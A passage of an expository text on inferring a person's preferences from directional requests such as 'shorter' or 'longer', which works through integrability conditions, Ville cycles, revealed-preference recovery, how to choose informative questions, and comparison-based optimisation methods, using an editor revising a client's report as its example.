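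According to Theorem 4, this method can compare any two states, whatever the field. The comparisons are continuous and are transitive among states in the same plane through the origin. They are transitive everywhere exactly when Ville's axiom holds. If the weak weak axiom holds, a mixture of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. Two fields lead to the same comparisons only if they point the same way at every state, and a small change in the field changes the comparisons only slightly.

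Ville's axiom therefore fixes the client's ranking of all drafts, which no number of questions about one draft could do. How strongly the client prefers one draft to another remains unknown, as it does with any comparisons. A different choice of $v$ can change the drafts' scores but not their order, and any other objective that fits the field is a relabelling of these scores.

### A client who goes round in circles

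Now let the report contain $x_1$ pages of charts, $x_2$ of examples and $x_3$ of quotations. This client thinks quotations need charts to back them up, charts need examples to explain them, and examples need quotations to make them credible. Each appetite is proportional to the amount of the thing that creates it:

$$g(x) = (x_3,\ x_1,\ x_2).$$

In Antonelli's condition, $c_{23}$, $c_{31}$ and $c_{12}$ all equal $-1$, so the left-hand side is $-x_3 - x_1 - x_2$. This is the negative of the report's length. It can't be zero when the amounts are positive, so the condition fails at every draft.

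We can find an actual cycle by keeping the length at three pages and going round a circle of radius 0.5 centred on one page of each. The circle passes through these drafts.

| Draft | Charts | Examples | Quotations | The client most wants more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Examples |
| B | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.80 | Quotations |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.41 | Charts |

Write a point on the circle as $(1,1,1) + 0.5u$, where $u$ is an arrow of length 1 that points outwards from the centre. Moving each coordinate along by one place turns $u$ by 120° within the plane, so

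$$g(x) = (1,1,1) + 0.5\,u_{120}.$$

The part $(1,1,1)$ is perpendicular to the plane and doesn't affect the dot product. If the editor goes from A to B to C, the direction of travel is $u$ turned by 90°, which is 30° from $u_{120}$. The objective, if there were one, would rise at every point of the circle at the rate

$$0.5\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.433$$

per unit of distance. (The number depends on how long we make the arrows in $g$, but the sign doesn't.) Yet after a full lap the report is exactly what it was at the start. No function can rise all the way round and return to its original value. Hosoya's method of comparing pairs gives the same result in miniature, with B above A, C above B, and A above C.

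Samuelson's consumer traded down by way of indifferent exchanges. This client would do so while welcoming every step. Let the editor go round as before but slowly remove an equal amount of charts, examples and quotations, so that the centre of the circle moves from $(1,1,1)$ to $(m,m,m)$. The slope along the path, per radian turned, is

$$3m\frac{dm}{dt} + 0.25\cos 30^\circ.$$

If $m^2$ falls steadily from 1 to 0.25 over one lap, this equals $-0.179 + 0.217$, which is still positive. The client approves every revision, and the report shrinks from three pages to one and a half, with half a page less of each ingredient.

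### Why two attributes pass and three usually fail

With two goods, the neutral directions at a state form a line, and following them from state to state gives a curve. If having more of a good is never worse, each curve separates better states from worse ones. An improving path can cross the curve only towards the better side, so it can't cross back. With three goods, the neutral directions at each state form a plane. Smooth surfaces can follow these planes at every state only if the planes at neighbouring states tilt in compatible ways, which a field of directions doesn't guarantee.

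The Antonelli matrix measures the mismatch. Divide $g$ by its last entry to get $\bar{g}$, which prices everything in units of the last good. The entries of the matrix are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\partial \bar{g}_i}{\partial x_j} - \frac{\partial \bar{g}_i}{\partial x_n}\,\bar{g}_j.$$

Entry $a_{ij}$ is the change in the client's price for good $i$ when they get a little more of good $j$ and pay for it in the last good at their own rate. For the circling client at one page of each, priced in quotations, it is

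$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Swapping quotations for a few more examples makes the client value charts less, at a rate of 2. Swapping quotations for a few more charts makes them value examples more, at a rate of 1. If the client had a single objective, these two numbers would be equal. Theorem 3 of Hosoya and a related proposition show that Ville's axiom holds exactly when the matrix is symmetric almost everywhere that the last good has a positive value. (Antonelli's equation covers the remaining states.)

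The weak weak axiom instead requires that the slope not start to rise along any neutral direction, which makes the matrix negative semi-definite. The circling client meets this condition everywhere on the circle, so the cycle comes entirely from the asymmetry.

With two goods the matrix is a single number, so it is always symmetric. With three goods, symmetry requires one equation to hold at each state, and with ten it requires 36. Hosoya proves that for three or more goods the fields that satisfy Ville's axiom are nowhere dense, meaning that every region in the space of possible fields contains a smaller region where no field satisfies it. A tiny change can therefore make a field that satisfies the axiom violate it. The weak weak axiom is less fragile, because a negative definite matrix stays negative definite after a small enough change.

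This result matters more for measurement than for judging how common consistent people are. An editor who estimated a perfectly consistent client's rates with small errors would almost always find some asymmetry, so an exact pass-or-fail test is of little use with real answers. The result doesn't show that consistent people are rare, because anyone with a fixed objective produces a field on the line, and real clients aren't points picked at random from the sheet.

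### Reaching the stopping point by small improvements

Hosoya also considers a consumer who doesn't know any objective and only sees which directions are improvements from their current state. The consumer follows a continuous rule that picks an improving direction at each affordable state and never exceeds the budget. Many rules do this, since any direction less than 90° from $g(x)$ is an improvement.

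Theorem 2 assumes that there is at most one stopping point for any prices and budget. Under this assumption, the weak weak axiom and Ville's axiom both hold if and only if every such rule is stable for every budget and set of prices with a stopping point. Stability means that a path leads to the stopping point if it starts close enough to that point, or if it continues forever within a bounded region that stays clear of zero amounts.

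If both axioms hold, there is an objective that peaks at the stopping point, and every step reduces the gap between its current value and its peak value. If Ville's axiom fails, some rule can follow a cycle forever. If only the weak weak axiom fails, some stopping point is not a local peak, so a consumer who starts at a better state nearby can't reach that stopping point through improvements.

The client with $g(x) = x$ shows why the theorem needs both parts of stability. At prices of 1 and a budget of 2, one possible rule pushes the client along the budget line away from one page of charts and one page of examples, until one of the two runs out. No such path continues forever, so the rule trivially satisfies the part about endless paths, but it fails the part about nearby starts.

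Whether the circling client's draft reaches the stopping point depends on which improvements the editor chooses. Within the three-page limit, that point is one page of each. An editor who always moves at right angles to the line from the point circles it forever, with the client's approval. An editor who always makes the change the client wants most, within the same limit, spirals inwards and has covered 97% of the distance to the point after one lap. A procedure can therefore work well with a client who has no objective. Hosoya's theorem requires every improving rule to succeed, which happens only with consistent clients.

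The circle here stays in the budget plane. Hosoya leaves open whether every field that violates Ville's axiom has such a cycle, or whether some cycles require the consumer to leave part of the budget unspent along the way.

### When the client can have too much

Most directional requests don't fit Hosoya's assumption that more is never worse. The original client, for example, wants 600 words at technical level 3, so the gradient is zero at that point and its entries change sign on either side. Economists have long considered cases where more is worse. In the encyclopedia entry *Utility*, the principle of decreasing marginal utility includes the claim that further doses of a commodity eventually do harm, and Georgescu-Roegen's 1936 article discusses a saturation region.

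Antonelli's condition is still necessary and sufficient for an objective that fits the field near any point where the gradient isn't zero. Hosoya identifies this with Frobenius' theorem, a nineteenth-century result that doesn't depend on the signs of the entries. But the local objectives may no longer combine into a single objective, and then Ville's axiom is stronger than Antonelli's condition. Hosoya cites a counterexample by Gérard Debreu.

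Even two attributes can fail once there is an ideal point. Consider a client with the field

$$g(L,T) = \bigl(-2(L-6) - k(T-3),\ \ -2(T-3) + k(L-6)\bigr).$$

With $k = 0$, this is the original client. With $k = 0.5$, the ideal point is still 600 words at level 3, but requests made anywhere else point slightly to one side of it. At 800 words and level 3, the request is $(-4, 1)$, so the client mainly wants the report shorter but would also like it a little more technical. At 600 words and level 5, the request is $(-1, -4)$, so the client mainly wants it less technical but also a little shorter.

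An editor could go from 800 words at level 3 to 600 words at level 5, then to 400 at level 3, 600 at level 1, and back to 800 at level 3. Every small step along the circle through these drafts is an improvement, at a rate of $k$ times the radius. Antonelli's condition can't detect this cycle, because it always holds when there are only two attributes. The neutral curves spiral around the ideal point, so they no longer separate better drafts from worse ones.

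The editor can avoid the problem by staying on one side of the ideal. If the client always wants both numbers to fall among reports longer than 600 words and above level 3, the neutral curves there slope one way and the guarantee for two attributes holds again. If the editor also knows the sizes of the gradients, Pareto's stricter condition works on both sides of the ideal. In this example it requires $-k = k$, so only the client without a twist ($k = 0$) satisfies it.

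With three or more attributes, the editor has to check both for local asymmetry and for cycles around the ideal point. The editor can skip both checks if there is a good reason to assume a particular kind of objective, such as a quadratic one, but then the conclusion that the directions fit one objective depends on that assumption.

### Measuring a small inconsistency

The client with a twist of $k = 0.005$ and the one with $k = 0.5$ both violate Ville's axiom. But the first violation is so small that, for most purposes, an editor could treat that client as someone who wants 600 words at level 3.

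*Approximately rational consumer demand and ville cycles* (Jerison and Jerison, 1992) provides such a measure for shoppers. It starts from the Slutsky matrix, which shows how purchases respond to prices after compensating the shopper for the change in purchasing power. This matrix plays the same role for purchases as the Antonelli matrix does for subjective values, and it is symmetric if the shopper maximises an objective. The paper relates the degree of asymmetry to how fast a shopper's real income can appear to rise along a cycle, and to the smallest distance between the shopper's actual demand and demand that some objective could explain.

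The twisted client gives a simple analogue of both. Moving round a circle at distance $r$ from the ideal point gives an improvement at the rate $kr$. The twisted client's gradient also differs from the original client's by an arrow of length $kr$. With $k = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, both quantities are 1, while the twisted client's gradient has length about 4.1. With $k = 0.005$ and the same $r$, both are 0.01.

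Even a small measure can be a concern. The paper starts from the observation that small departures from optimising can have substantial effects on whole markets. The practical risk is smaller for a single report, though an editor who made thousands of revisions without checking earlier versions could still drift a long way.

### Irrational clients and changing ones

Georgescu-Roegen, as Oliveira and Portella describe him, thought that people's preferences change as they move, because each experience affects how they value the next thing. On this view, a cycle isn't necessarily the defect in the person that Samuelson's word "cheated" suggests. The client who returns to draft A has since read B and C, and may want something different. The path is closed only if the state is defined as the draft alone. If the state included what the client had read, the path wouldn't be closed and so wouldn't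 violate Ville's axiom.

If this defence treats every cycle as a change in the person, no answers could ever conflict with a fixed objective. Lenfant quotes the psychologist George Katona, who complained in 1953 that economists could attribute any contradiction of utility theory to a change of tastes.

An editor can partly separate the two explanations by returning to draft A and repeating the original questions. If the client's answers have changed, the requested direction depends on more than the current draft, so the field $g(x)$ was the wrong model. An unlisted attribute could explain the change only if it differed between the two visits to A, as the client's familiarity with the material would. If the answers are the same and a second pass through the drafts matches the first, a change in taste is a poor explanation. The client then has stable local preferences that no objective over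 these three attributes can fit.

A third possibility is that the client makes ordinary mistakes. Georgescu-Roegen thought that people often can't tell which of two similar options they prefer, and proposed modeling the choice as a probability instead of a fixed answer. In that model, a person sometimes picks the option they like less, but does so less often as they become familiar with the options. Such errors are especially likely in a cycle of tiny steps, because the client has very little to notice at each step. Asking about the same step several times without changing the draft would show how much the answers vary by chance. The circling client also passes this test if they consistently prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, since these drafts differ by more than half a page of material. The editor could still find a report that satisfies the client, but could not say which of the three drafts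 the client likes best.

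## How many answers are needed, and which questions to ask

An editor who knew which direction of change the client preferred at every possible draft could work out the client's full ranking of drafts, provided those directions were all consistent with a single objective. In practice, an editor has a few dozen answers at most. Whether those are enough depends on what the editor can assume about the client and which questions the client answered.

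### What a purchase reveals

Economists have mostly studied this problem with purchases. Take the client from the last section, who likes two drafts equally if they have the same value of $x^2y$, where $x$ is pages of charts and $y$ is pages of examples. Suppose each page costs £20, and the client has £60 and buys 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples. The client could have swapped a little of either kind for the same amount of the other, and would have done so if they had wanted to. Their marginal rate of substitution at this draft must therefore be one for one, the same as the ratio of the prices.

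If the client's indifference curve is smooth and the client buys some of both, the curve is tangent to the budget line at the chosen draft, as *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes. A purchase therefore gives the direction of the gradient at that one draft, much as a series of small requests would.

A purchase also shows how the client ranks some of the drafts. The client could have bought any draft that cost £60 or less, so they like none of those better than the one they bought. A draft with 1 page of charts and 2.4 of examples would have cost £68, so this purchase doesn't show how the client ranks it. A second purchase can. Suppose charts now cost £40 a page and examples £20, and the client has a budget of £90 and buys 1.5 pages of each. That draft would have cost £60 at the old prices, and the draft with 1 page of charts and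 2.4 of examples costs £88 at the new ones. The client therefore prefers 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples to 1.5 pages of each, and 1.5 pages of each to 1 page of charts and 2.4 of examples.

According to a theorem Sydney Afriat published in 1967, a finite list of purchases fits some increasing objective exactly when chains like this one never form a loop. The theorem doesn't identify the right objective, and usually a great many fit.

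### When purchases determine the ranking

Suppose the editor knew what the client would buy at every combination of prices and income. Hosoya turns this information into an objective by asking how much money the client would need, at fixed reference prices $\bar p$, to be as well off as they are with a given draft. Start with the prices $p$ and income $m$ at which the client buys that draft. Move the prices gradually to $\bar p$, and keep adjusting the client's income $c$ by the change in the cost of what they are buying:

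$$\dot c(t) = f\bigl((1-t)p + t\bar p,\ c(t)\bigr)\cdot(\bar p - p), \qquad c(0) = m.$$

Here $f$ gives the client's purchases, and the final income $c(1)$ is the draft's score. If the reference prices are £40 for charts and £20 for examples, the draft with 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples scores about £95. The draft with 1.5 pages of each scores £90, and the draft with 1 page of charts and 2.4 of examples scores about £80.

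The method requires the equation to have only one solution. Hosoya's condition for this is that purchases are income-Lipschitzian, meaning that within any bounded range of prices and incomes that stays away from zero, a change in income changes purchases by at most a fixed multiple of that change. *Recoverability revisited* (Hosoya, 2020) adds that the purchases must cover a wide enough range of baskets.

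The second condition is easy to violate. One client might think a chart without a matching example is worthless, while another finds it annoying. Their objectives could be $\min(x,y)$ and $\min(x,y) - |x-y|$. Both clients buy equal amounts of charts and examples at any prices, so we can't distinguish the two objectives from purchases.

Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, put the Lipschitz condition on the preferences themselves. *Exact inference from finite market data* (Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis, 2021) restates the result, which covers people who always want more and whose preferences are continuous and strictly convex. The result also requires that, within a bounded region, the gap between two neighbouring indifference curves at one place be at most a fixed multiple of the gap at another. If two such people would make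 the same purchases at all prices, they have the same ranking.

### Two rankings with the same rates of exchange

The result fails without the spacing condition. Mas-Colell showed this with an example by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) explain in *Preference Identification* that the two preferences in the example have the same marginal rate of substitution at the sampled points.

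This sounds impossible, since following the rates from draft to draft ought to produce the indifference curves. But a small alteration to the client above gives two clients, Cleo and Dan, with this property. Start from 1 page of charts and 4 of examples. With $x$ pages of charts, the original client would be equally happy with $4/x^2$ pages of examples. Cleo and Dan need $4/x^2 + w$, where $w$ starts at zero and grows as the editor adds charts:

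$$\frac{dw}{dx} = \sqrt{2.8\,d(w)}.$$

Here $d(w)$ is the distance from $w$ to the nearest "stop". The stops between 0 and 0.05 are the points that remain after deleting the middle seven-ninths of that interval, then the middle seven-ninths of each remaining piece, and so on forever. The pattern repeats every 0.05. The growth of $w$ slows to zero at every stop and then picks up again.

Cleo's $w$ passes through the stops without spending any time at them and reaches 0.05 after exactly one more page of charts. Dan's obeys the same equation but spends a total of one page of charts at the stops, so by that point it has reached only 0.025. The equation allows both because it requires $w$ to have a growth rate of zero at a stop, and staying there meets that requirement. Because there are uncountably many stops, the time Dan's $w$ spends at them can be spread so that no single stop accounts for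 any of it. If one did, some of Dan's indifference curves would merge.

At every draft with between 1 and 2 pages of charts, Cleo and Dan would exchange charts for examples at the same rate, so any prices that lead one of them to buy such a draft lead the other to buy it too. But they differ when choosing between a draft with 1 page of charts and 4 of examples and a draft with 2 pages of charts and 1.04 of examples. Cleo would need 1.05 pages of examples to accept the second draft, so she takes the first. Dan needs only 1.025, so he takes the second. Chambers and colleagues likewise note that Shapley's example poses no problem when the data are direct comparisons. Mas-Colell's condition excludes Cleo and Dan because their indifference curves crowd together without limit near each stop.

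### Why a long list of comparisons may not be enough

Comparisons avoid Shapley's problem but have a different one. In the model of Chambers and colleagues, an experimenter asks a person to choose between pairs of alternatives. The alternatives are dense, meaning there is one as close as we like to any point, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair. The person's preference is continuous, so a strict preference still holds under small enough changes to both alternatives. With the complete infinite list of answers, the experimenter could work out the person's entire ranking.

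After any finite number of questions from the list, the experimenter can still be badly wrong. Suppose a person ranks the numbers from 0 to 1 by size, and the experimenter asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. At some point, the smallest fraction asked about might be 0.02 and the largest 0.97. An objective that rises from 0.02 to 0.97 fits all the answers, even if it also rises steeply as the number falls from 0.02 to 0 and drops steeply from 0.97 to 1, so that it ranks 0 above 1. A question about 0.01 might rule out this objective, but another objective can do the same thing closer to the ends. The hidden bump at 200 words caused the same problem, except that here the unexplored gaps can be as narrow as we like.

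The paper also proves that, whatever the person's continuous preference is, the experimenter can fit every answer perfectly at each stage and still approach the conclusion that the person is indifferent between everything. An objective can reproduce the answers but fluctuate so much between the tested alternatives that, near any two alternatives, it ranks some pairs one way and some the other. The standard measure of distance between preferences allows for small shifts in the alternatives, so it counts such an objective as close to total indifference.

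Monotonicity, the assumption that more is better, rules out the wiggles. Suppose the client with $x^2y$ picks 2 pages of charts and 1 of examples over 1 page of charts and 3 of examples. If more of either is always better, the client must also prefer 2.2 pages of charts and 1.1 of examples to 0.9 and 2.8, which the editor never asked about, so one answer also settles many other pairs. Chambers and colleagues show that, for baskets of goods, continuous and monotone estimates then approach the person's true preference whichever estimates the experimenter picks. This holds even if the experimenter can't tell a strict preference from a tie.

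But more isn't always better for someone who wants a 600-word report. A later version of the paper, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, uses a weaker condition called local strictness. Whenever $a$ is at least as good as $b$, some alternative near $a$ must be strictly better than some alternative near $b$. The client whose ideal is 600 words at level 3 satisfies this condition, because moving any other draft slightly towards the ideal improves it. If $a$ is already the ideal, the editor can make $b$ slightly worse instead. Wiggly objectives can also satisfy the condition, so the editor has to restrict the set of candidates too. One suitable set contains every objective that falls with distance from an ideal point between 0 and 2,000 words and between levels 0 and 10.

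The later version also allows for mistakes, which the halving method for finding a gradient did not. The experimenter draws pairs of alternatives at random, and the person chooses the better one more often than not. The estimate is the candidate preference that disagrees with the fewest answers. Under similar conditions it approaches the true preference, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how often the person errs.

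### Rankings are easier to recover than scores

Estimates of an objective can all give the correct ranking and still converge to an objective that does not. Suppose a client always wants more pages of examples, and after $k$ answers the editor estimates that the client scores a draft with $y$ pages of examples at $y/k$. Every estimate ranks the drafts correctly, but as $k$ grows the scores shrink towards zero, and the limiting objective treats all drafts as equal.

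*Preference Identification* shows that for strictly monotone preferences the editor can always choose scores that approach a given objective, but carelessly chosen scores may approach a different objective or fail to converge. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) finds the same problem with objectives that theorists regard as uniquely determined by a person's preferences, and argues that proving uniqueness doesn't show that the objective can be recovered from choices. One remedy is to fix the scale in advance, for instance by matching every draft with an equally good multiple of one fixed draft, as before, so that the scores can't drift while the ranking stays the same.

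### How many answers are enough

The results so far concern what happens as the number of answers grows without limit. Kübler and colleagues ask when finitely many answers are enough to settle a question for certain. For direct comparisons, they need to assume only continuity and monotonicity. If the client prefers draft $a$ to draft $b$, the editor will eventually ask about a pair in which the first draft has slightly less of everything than $a$ and the second has slightly more of everything than $b$. The client will still pick the first, which proves that the client prefers $a$ to $b$.

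Pairs with closer scores take longer to settle. The client with $x^2y$ gives a score of 4 to 2 pages of charts with 1 of examples, and 3.9 to 1 page of charts with 3.9 of examples. A question comparing 1.995 pages of charts and 0.995 of examples with 1.001 of charts and 3.91 of examples would settle which is better, but much cruder questions would not. No number of answers fixed in advance can settle every pair, because some pairs will always be too close. However, undecided pairs become rare as the number of answers grows. *Identification of preferences, demand and equilibrium with finite data* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, proves that with enough answers the editor can predict the choice from a randomly drawn pair with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

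With purchases, the editor also needs Mas-Colell's conditions. If they hold and the observed prices eventually come close to every possible price, a chain of purchases like the one above will in time connect any two drafts if the client prefers one to the other. No chain could connect Cleo's two drafts, because Dan would make the same purchases but has the opposite preference. Under the same conditions, the editor can also predict, to within any chosen margin, what the client would buy at new prices.

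No finite set of purchases can test the Lipschitz condition, but the paper shows that it is necessary. The 2022 revision reports a similar finding by Beigman and Vohra. Without the condition, the possible patterns of demand are too varied for any sample size fixed in advance to make approximately correct predictions probable. The revision adds that the results don't apply directly to real data, which contain measurement errors and reflect changing tastes.

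### Asking about distant drafts

The theorems hold for questions asked in any order, as long as the questions eventually reach every part of the space. An editor who chooses each question can infer the goal with far fewer.

Suppose the technical level is settled, and the client prefers whichever draft is closer in length to an ideal somewhere between 0 and 1,000 words. A choice between two lengths then shows which side of their midpoint the ideal is on. If the client picks 200 words over 800, the ideal is below 500. Four comparisons, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to about 60 words. With random midpoints, the editor would need about 30 comparisons to narrow the range that much on average.

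Ana would keep cutting words forever, while Ben's ideal report has 800 words. They gave the same answers to all small requests at 1,000 words, and both would also pick 850 words over 950. They disagree about any two lengths with a midpoint below 800, such as 700 and 850. A choice between 200 and 800 words is a safer test than 700 against 850, because Ben likes 700 words almost as much as 850 and could easily pick the wrong one, but he is unlikely to pick 200 by mistake.

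The midpoint inference assumes that 100 words too many are as bad as 100 too few. If the editor knows only that the client's satisfaction rises to a single peak and then falls, a client who picks 200 words over 800 has shown only that the ideal is below 800.

### Asking from a different starting point

The editor can also show the client a 500-word draft and ask again, "shorter or longer?" If the client asked for cuts at 1,000 words and now wants the text longer, the ideal length is between 500 and 1,000. This works for any single-peaked objective, symmetric or not. The client only has to judge which direction would improve the draft in front of them, which may be easier than imagining two drafts that don't exist yet.

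With two attributes, a second starting point gives even more. If the editor knows that the original client's objective is quadratic with equal weights, the direction at 1,000 words and level 5 gives one line through the ideal point. At 400 words and level 5, the gradient is $(4, -4)$, which gives a second line:

$$(10, 5) + s\,(-2, -1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (4, 5) + t\,(1, -1).$$

The lines cross at $(6, 3)$, the client's ideal point.

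If the editor doesn't know the weights or how the attributes interact, two drafts are too few. With two attributes, the direction requested at each draft supplies only one of the 4 numbers that define a quadratic ranking, so the editor needs at least four drafts. With ten attributes, each direction supplies 9 of the 64 numbers, so the editor needs at least eight.

### Asking where to stop, and why

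"How long should it be?" is the obvious question, and one answer may replace several comparisons. But it can be ambiguous if attributes interact. Consider a client with the objective

$$U(L,T) = -(L-6)^2 - (T-3)^2 - (L-6)(T-3).$$

The ideal is still 600 words at level 3, but if the text stays at level 5, the best length is 500 words. A client who answers "500" with the present text in mind will get a report that is too short if the editor also simplifies it. When asking, the editor should therefore say what will happen to the other attributes. The question also works better for length than for warmth, because warmth has no familiar unit.

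Asking "Why do you want it shorter?" can be more informative than asking for a number. From "It has to fit on a slide", the editor can infer roughly how long the text can be, and also that it should have simple sentences and no footnotes. "The third paragraph rambles" suggests a small cut in one place. A reason can therefore reveal preferences about attributes the editor hadn't thought to ask about, but it is useful only if the editor knows what follows from it, such as how many words fit on a slide.

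### Choosing by expected information or by worst case

An editor with several possible questions needs a way to rank them. One way is to calculate how much each is expected to reduce the editor's uncertainty. If the client's objective fully determines the answer, the expected information in bits is

$$I = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. A question with two equally likely answers gives 1 bit, and one with a certain answer gives nothing.

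The three clients who might have said "make it shorter" at the very start wanted 900 words, 200 words and no report at all. Suppose the editor gives these readings probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and assumes that each client prefers whichever of two lengths is closer to their ideal. The editor then hears a rumour that the project has been cancelled and changes the probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%.

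The other way to rank questions is by worst-case regret. This is the most the client could lose, compared with their best outcome, if the editor does as well as possible after hearing the answer. Here the loss is the difference in word count between the finished report and the client's ideal.

| Question | Bits before the rumour | Bits after the rumour | Worst-case regret (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
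| 950 words or 1,000? | 0 | 0 | 450 |
| 200 words or 800? | 0.97 | 0.72 | 100 |
| 200 words or no report? | 0.47 | 1.00 | 350 |
| Why shorter? | 1.30 | 1.49 | 0 |

All three clients would choose 950 words over 1,000, so that question is useless. Asking why is the best question by either standard, if the client gives a clear answer. The two standards can favour different questions when choosing between the two distant comparisons. After the rumour, "200 words or no report?" gives more information because it splits the probabilities evenly. But if the client answers "200 words", the ideal could be 200 or 900. The editor's safest choice is then 550 words, which might be 350 off. "200 words or 800?" never leaves the editor more than 100 words off.

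Expected information suits an editor who can ask again. After the rumour, the editor needs 1.5 questions on average to identify the client if they start with "200 words or no report?" and ask the other comparison only if necessary, compared with 1.8 in the opposite order. Worst-case regret suits an editor who must deliver after one question, and it doesn't depend on the probabilities, which are guesses. Both standards depend on the list of readings, so neither helps with a client who wants 400 words for a newsletter if the editor never listed that reading.

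Questions provide less information when the client sometimes answers wrongly. Before the rumour, "200 words or 800?" would provide 0.97 bits if the client always answered correctly, but only 0.51 if one answer in ten were wrong. Some questions also take more work to ask than others. The editor has to write both versions to offer a real choice between 200 and 800 words, but can ask for the reason in one line of an email.

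## Reaching the goal by repeated requests without learning the objective

An editor can find the report a client wants without learning much else about the client's preferences. If the client will look at several drafts, the editor can send one, revise it each time the client says "shorter" or "longer", and stop when the client asks for no more changes.

### Halving the range

Suppose the report can be 0 to 1,000 words long, and the client's satisfaction rises to a single peak at 600 words and then falls. The client reads a 500-word draft and says "longer", so the editor rules out every length below 500. The client says "shorter" to the next draft, which has 750 words, and again to the one after that, which has 625. Each reply halves the remaining range, so after ten replies it is about one word wide ($1000/2^{10}$).

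Mathematicians call this procedure bisection. The client never has to say how much shorter the text should be, and may not have been able to give a number at the start.

### Ruling out distant drafts

In bisection, "shorter" rules out all longer drafts, including ones the client has never seen. With several attributes, the editor can do something similar if the objective is quasi-concave, because any draft $y$ that the gradient at $x$ points away from is then worse than $x$. Suppose instead that $y$ were at least as good as $x$. Every mixture of the two would then be at least as good as $x$, including mixtures that are almost entirely $x$. But those mixtures are small steps from $x$ towards $y$, which make the report worse because the gradient at $x$ points away from $y$.

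The editor needs the direction of the gradient for this, and a single request doesn't reveal it. The client from the last section, whose preferred length depends on the technical level, wants 600 words at level 3 but only 500 if the text stays at level 5. Shown 550 words at level 5, the client truthfully says "shorter". If the editor then ruled out everything above 550 words, they would rule out the ideal. The gradient at that draft is $(-1, -3.5)$, so the client mostly wants a less technical text. The change that leads to the ideal is $(0.5, -2)$, and its dot product with the gradient is 6.5, so a cut based on the whole gradient keeps the ideal.

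A cutting-plane method makes such cuts repeatedly. It starts with a region that must contain the ideal, finds the gradient's direction at a draft near the centre, discards the part of the region behind that draft, and moves to the centre of what is left. Scheinberg and Xiong show that the cuts are valid even if nobody has assigned numbers to the drafts, as long as the client's ranking has the mixture property and a smooth boundary separates better drafts from worse ones. If the editor can't produce the draft at the centre, they can make the cut without asking the client anything, because they already know which side the possible drafts are on.

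### From yes-or-no answers to a cut

*Smooth Convex Optimization using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles* (Karabag, Neary and Topcu, 2021) gives a complete procedure of this kind based on yes-or-no answers. Its directional-preference oracle is like an idealised client. The editor names any draft and any direction of change, and the oracle always correctly says whether the objective rises or falls in that direction. The objective must be concave, a stronger condition than quasi-concavity, and its slope must stay below a known limit.

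The original client wants 600 words at level 3. The present draft is at $(10, 5)$, where a unit is 100 words or one technical level. If the editor knows that the ideal lies within 5 units of the draft, the region to search is a disc.

The first stage narrows the cone of possible gradients. The editor asks about perpendicular directions, one for each attribute, here "shorter" and "less technical". If both answers are yes, a quarter of the circle of possible directions remains. The editor encloses the remaining directions in a new, narrower cone, rotates the set of directions to ask about so that one points along the middle of that cone, and asks again. With $n$ attributes, each round multiplies the sine of the cone's half-angle by at most $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$.

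The pruning stops once the sine of the cone's half-angle is at most $1/(2n)$. For two attributes, that is a half-angle of about 14.5°. In the earlier table of trades between words and technical level, the editor reached this point with the fourth answer, which placed the angle between 22.5° and 45°. Karabag and colleagues would use six questions, because in each new round they also ask about the middle of the cone, where the answer is already known.

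In the second stage, the editor cuts away part of the disc. The editor's best guess at the angle is now 33.75°, but the true angle is 26.6°, so a cut through the centre could discard the ideal. The editor therefore moves the cut back by $1/(2n)$ of the radius, here a quarter, and discards only what lies behind it. The smallest ellipse around the rest has about 93% of the disc's area, and its centre is a draft of about 931 words at level 4.5. The editor rescales the attributes so that the ellipse becomes a circle and starts again. If the direction were exact, the editor could cut through the centre, and the ellipse would have 77% of the area, according to a formula in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*.

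After enough cuts, one of the centres must be close to the best draft. The editor doesn't know which one, and the oracle can't compare two distant drafts. So the editor takes two centres at a time and uses bisection on the line between them to find a draft about as good as the better centre.

Write $R$ for the radius of the region, $M$ for the limit on the slope, and $\varepsilon$ for how far below the best possible score the final draft may fall. The number of answers is at most

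$$nK\lceil 2n\ln(2n)\rceil + K\log_2\frac{RM(K+1)}{\varepsilon}, \qquad K = \left\lceil 8n(n+1)\ln\frac{2RM}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

The number of cuts, $K$, grows roughly with the square of $n$. Each cut needs about $n\ln n$ rounds of $n$ questions, so the total number of questions grows roughly with the fourth power of $n$.

For two attributes and $RM/\varepsilon = 100$, the formula gives 255 cuts and about 6,800 answers. Choosing among the centres takes more than half of these answers. For the original client, this accuracy means a draft within about 100 words of the ideal if the technical level is right. With five attributes the bound is about 174,000 answers, and with ten it is 2.9 million. These are worst-case guarantees, and an actual search could finish much sooner. The theoretical advance was a bound that is a power of $n$, since Karabag and colleagues knew of no earlier one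 for methods that only compare pairs of states.

Later work has reduced the power from four to about two. Half of this reduction comes from Tao and colleagues' faster way of finding a gradient's direction, and the other half comes from better rules for choosing the centre, which need about $n$ cuts instead of $n^2$.

*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* describes a method that doesn't keep a region. At each draft, the method finds the gradient's direction and searches along it for the best draft. It then searches a plane that contains the first draft, this best draft, and the sum of all the directions so far. Ignoring logarithms, the number of comparisons grows with $n\sqrt{A}$, where $A$ rises with the accuracy required. The paper also shows that any method based on comparisons needs at least about $n\sqrt{A}$ of them to guarantee success, or $n^2$ if that is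 smaller. A client with many relevant attributes may therefore have to answer many questions, however well the editor chooses them.

### Following requests while the room warms up

A room takes time to respond to "turn the heating up", a complication that doesn't arise with "make it shorter". Someone who keeps asking for more heat while the radiators are still warming up will end up too hot. Wang, Xu and Jones (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop*, warn that following people's preferences directly can make a system unstable, and propose a controller that accounts for the delay.

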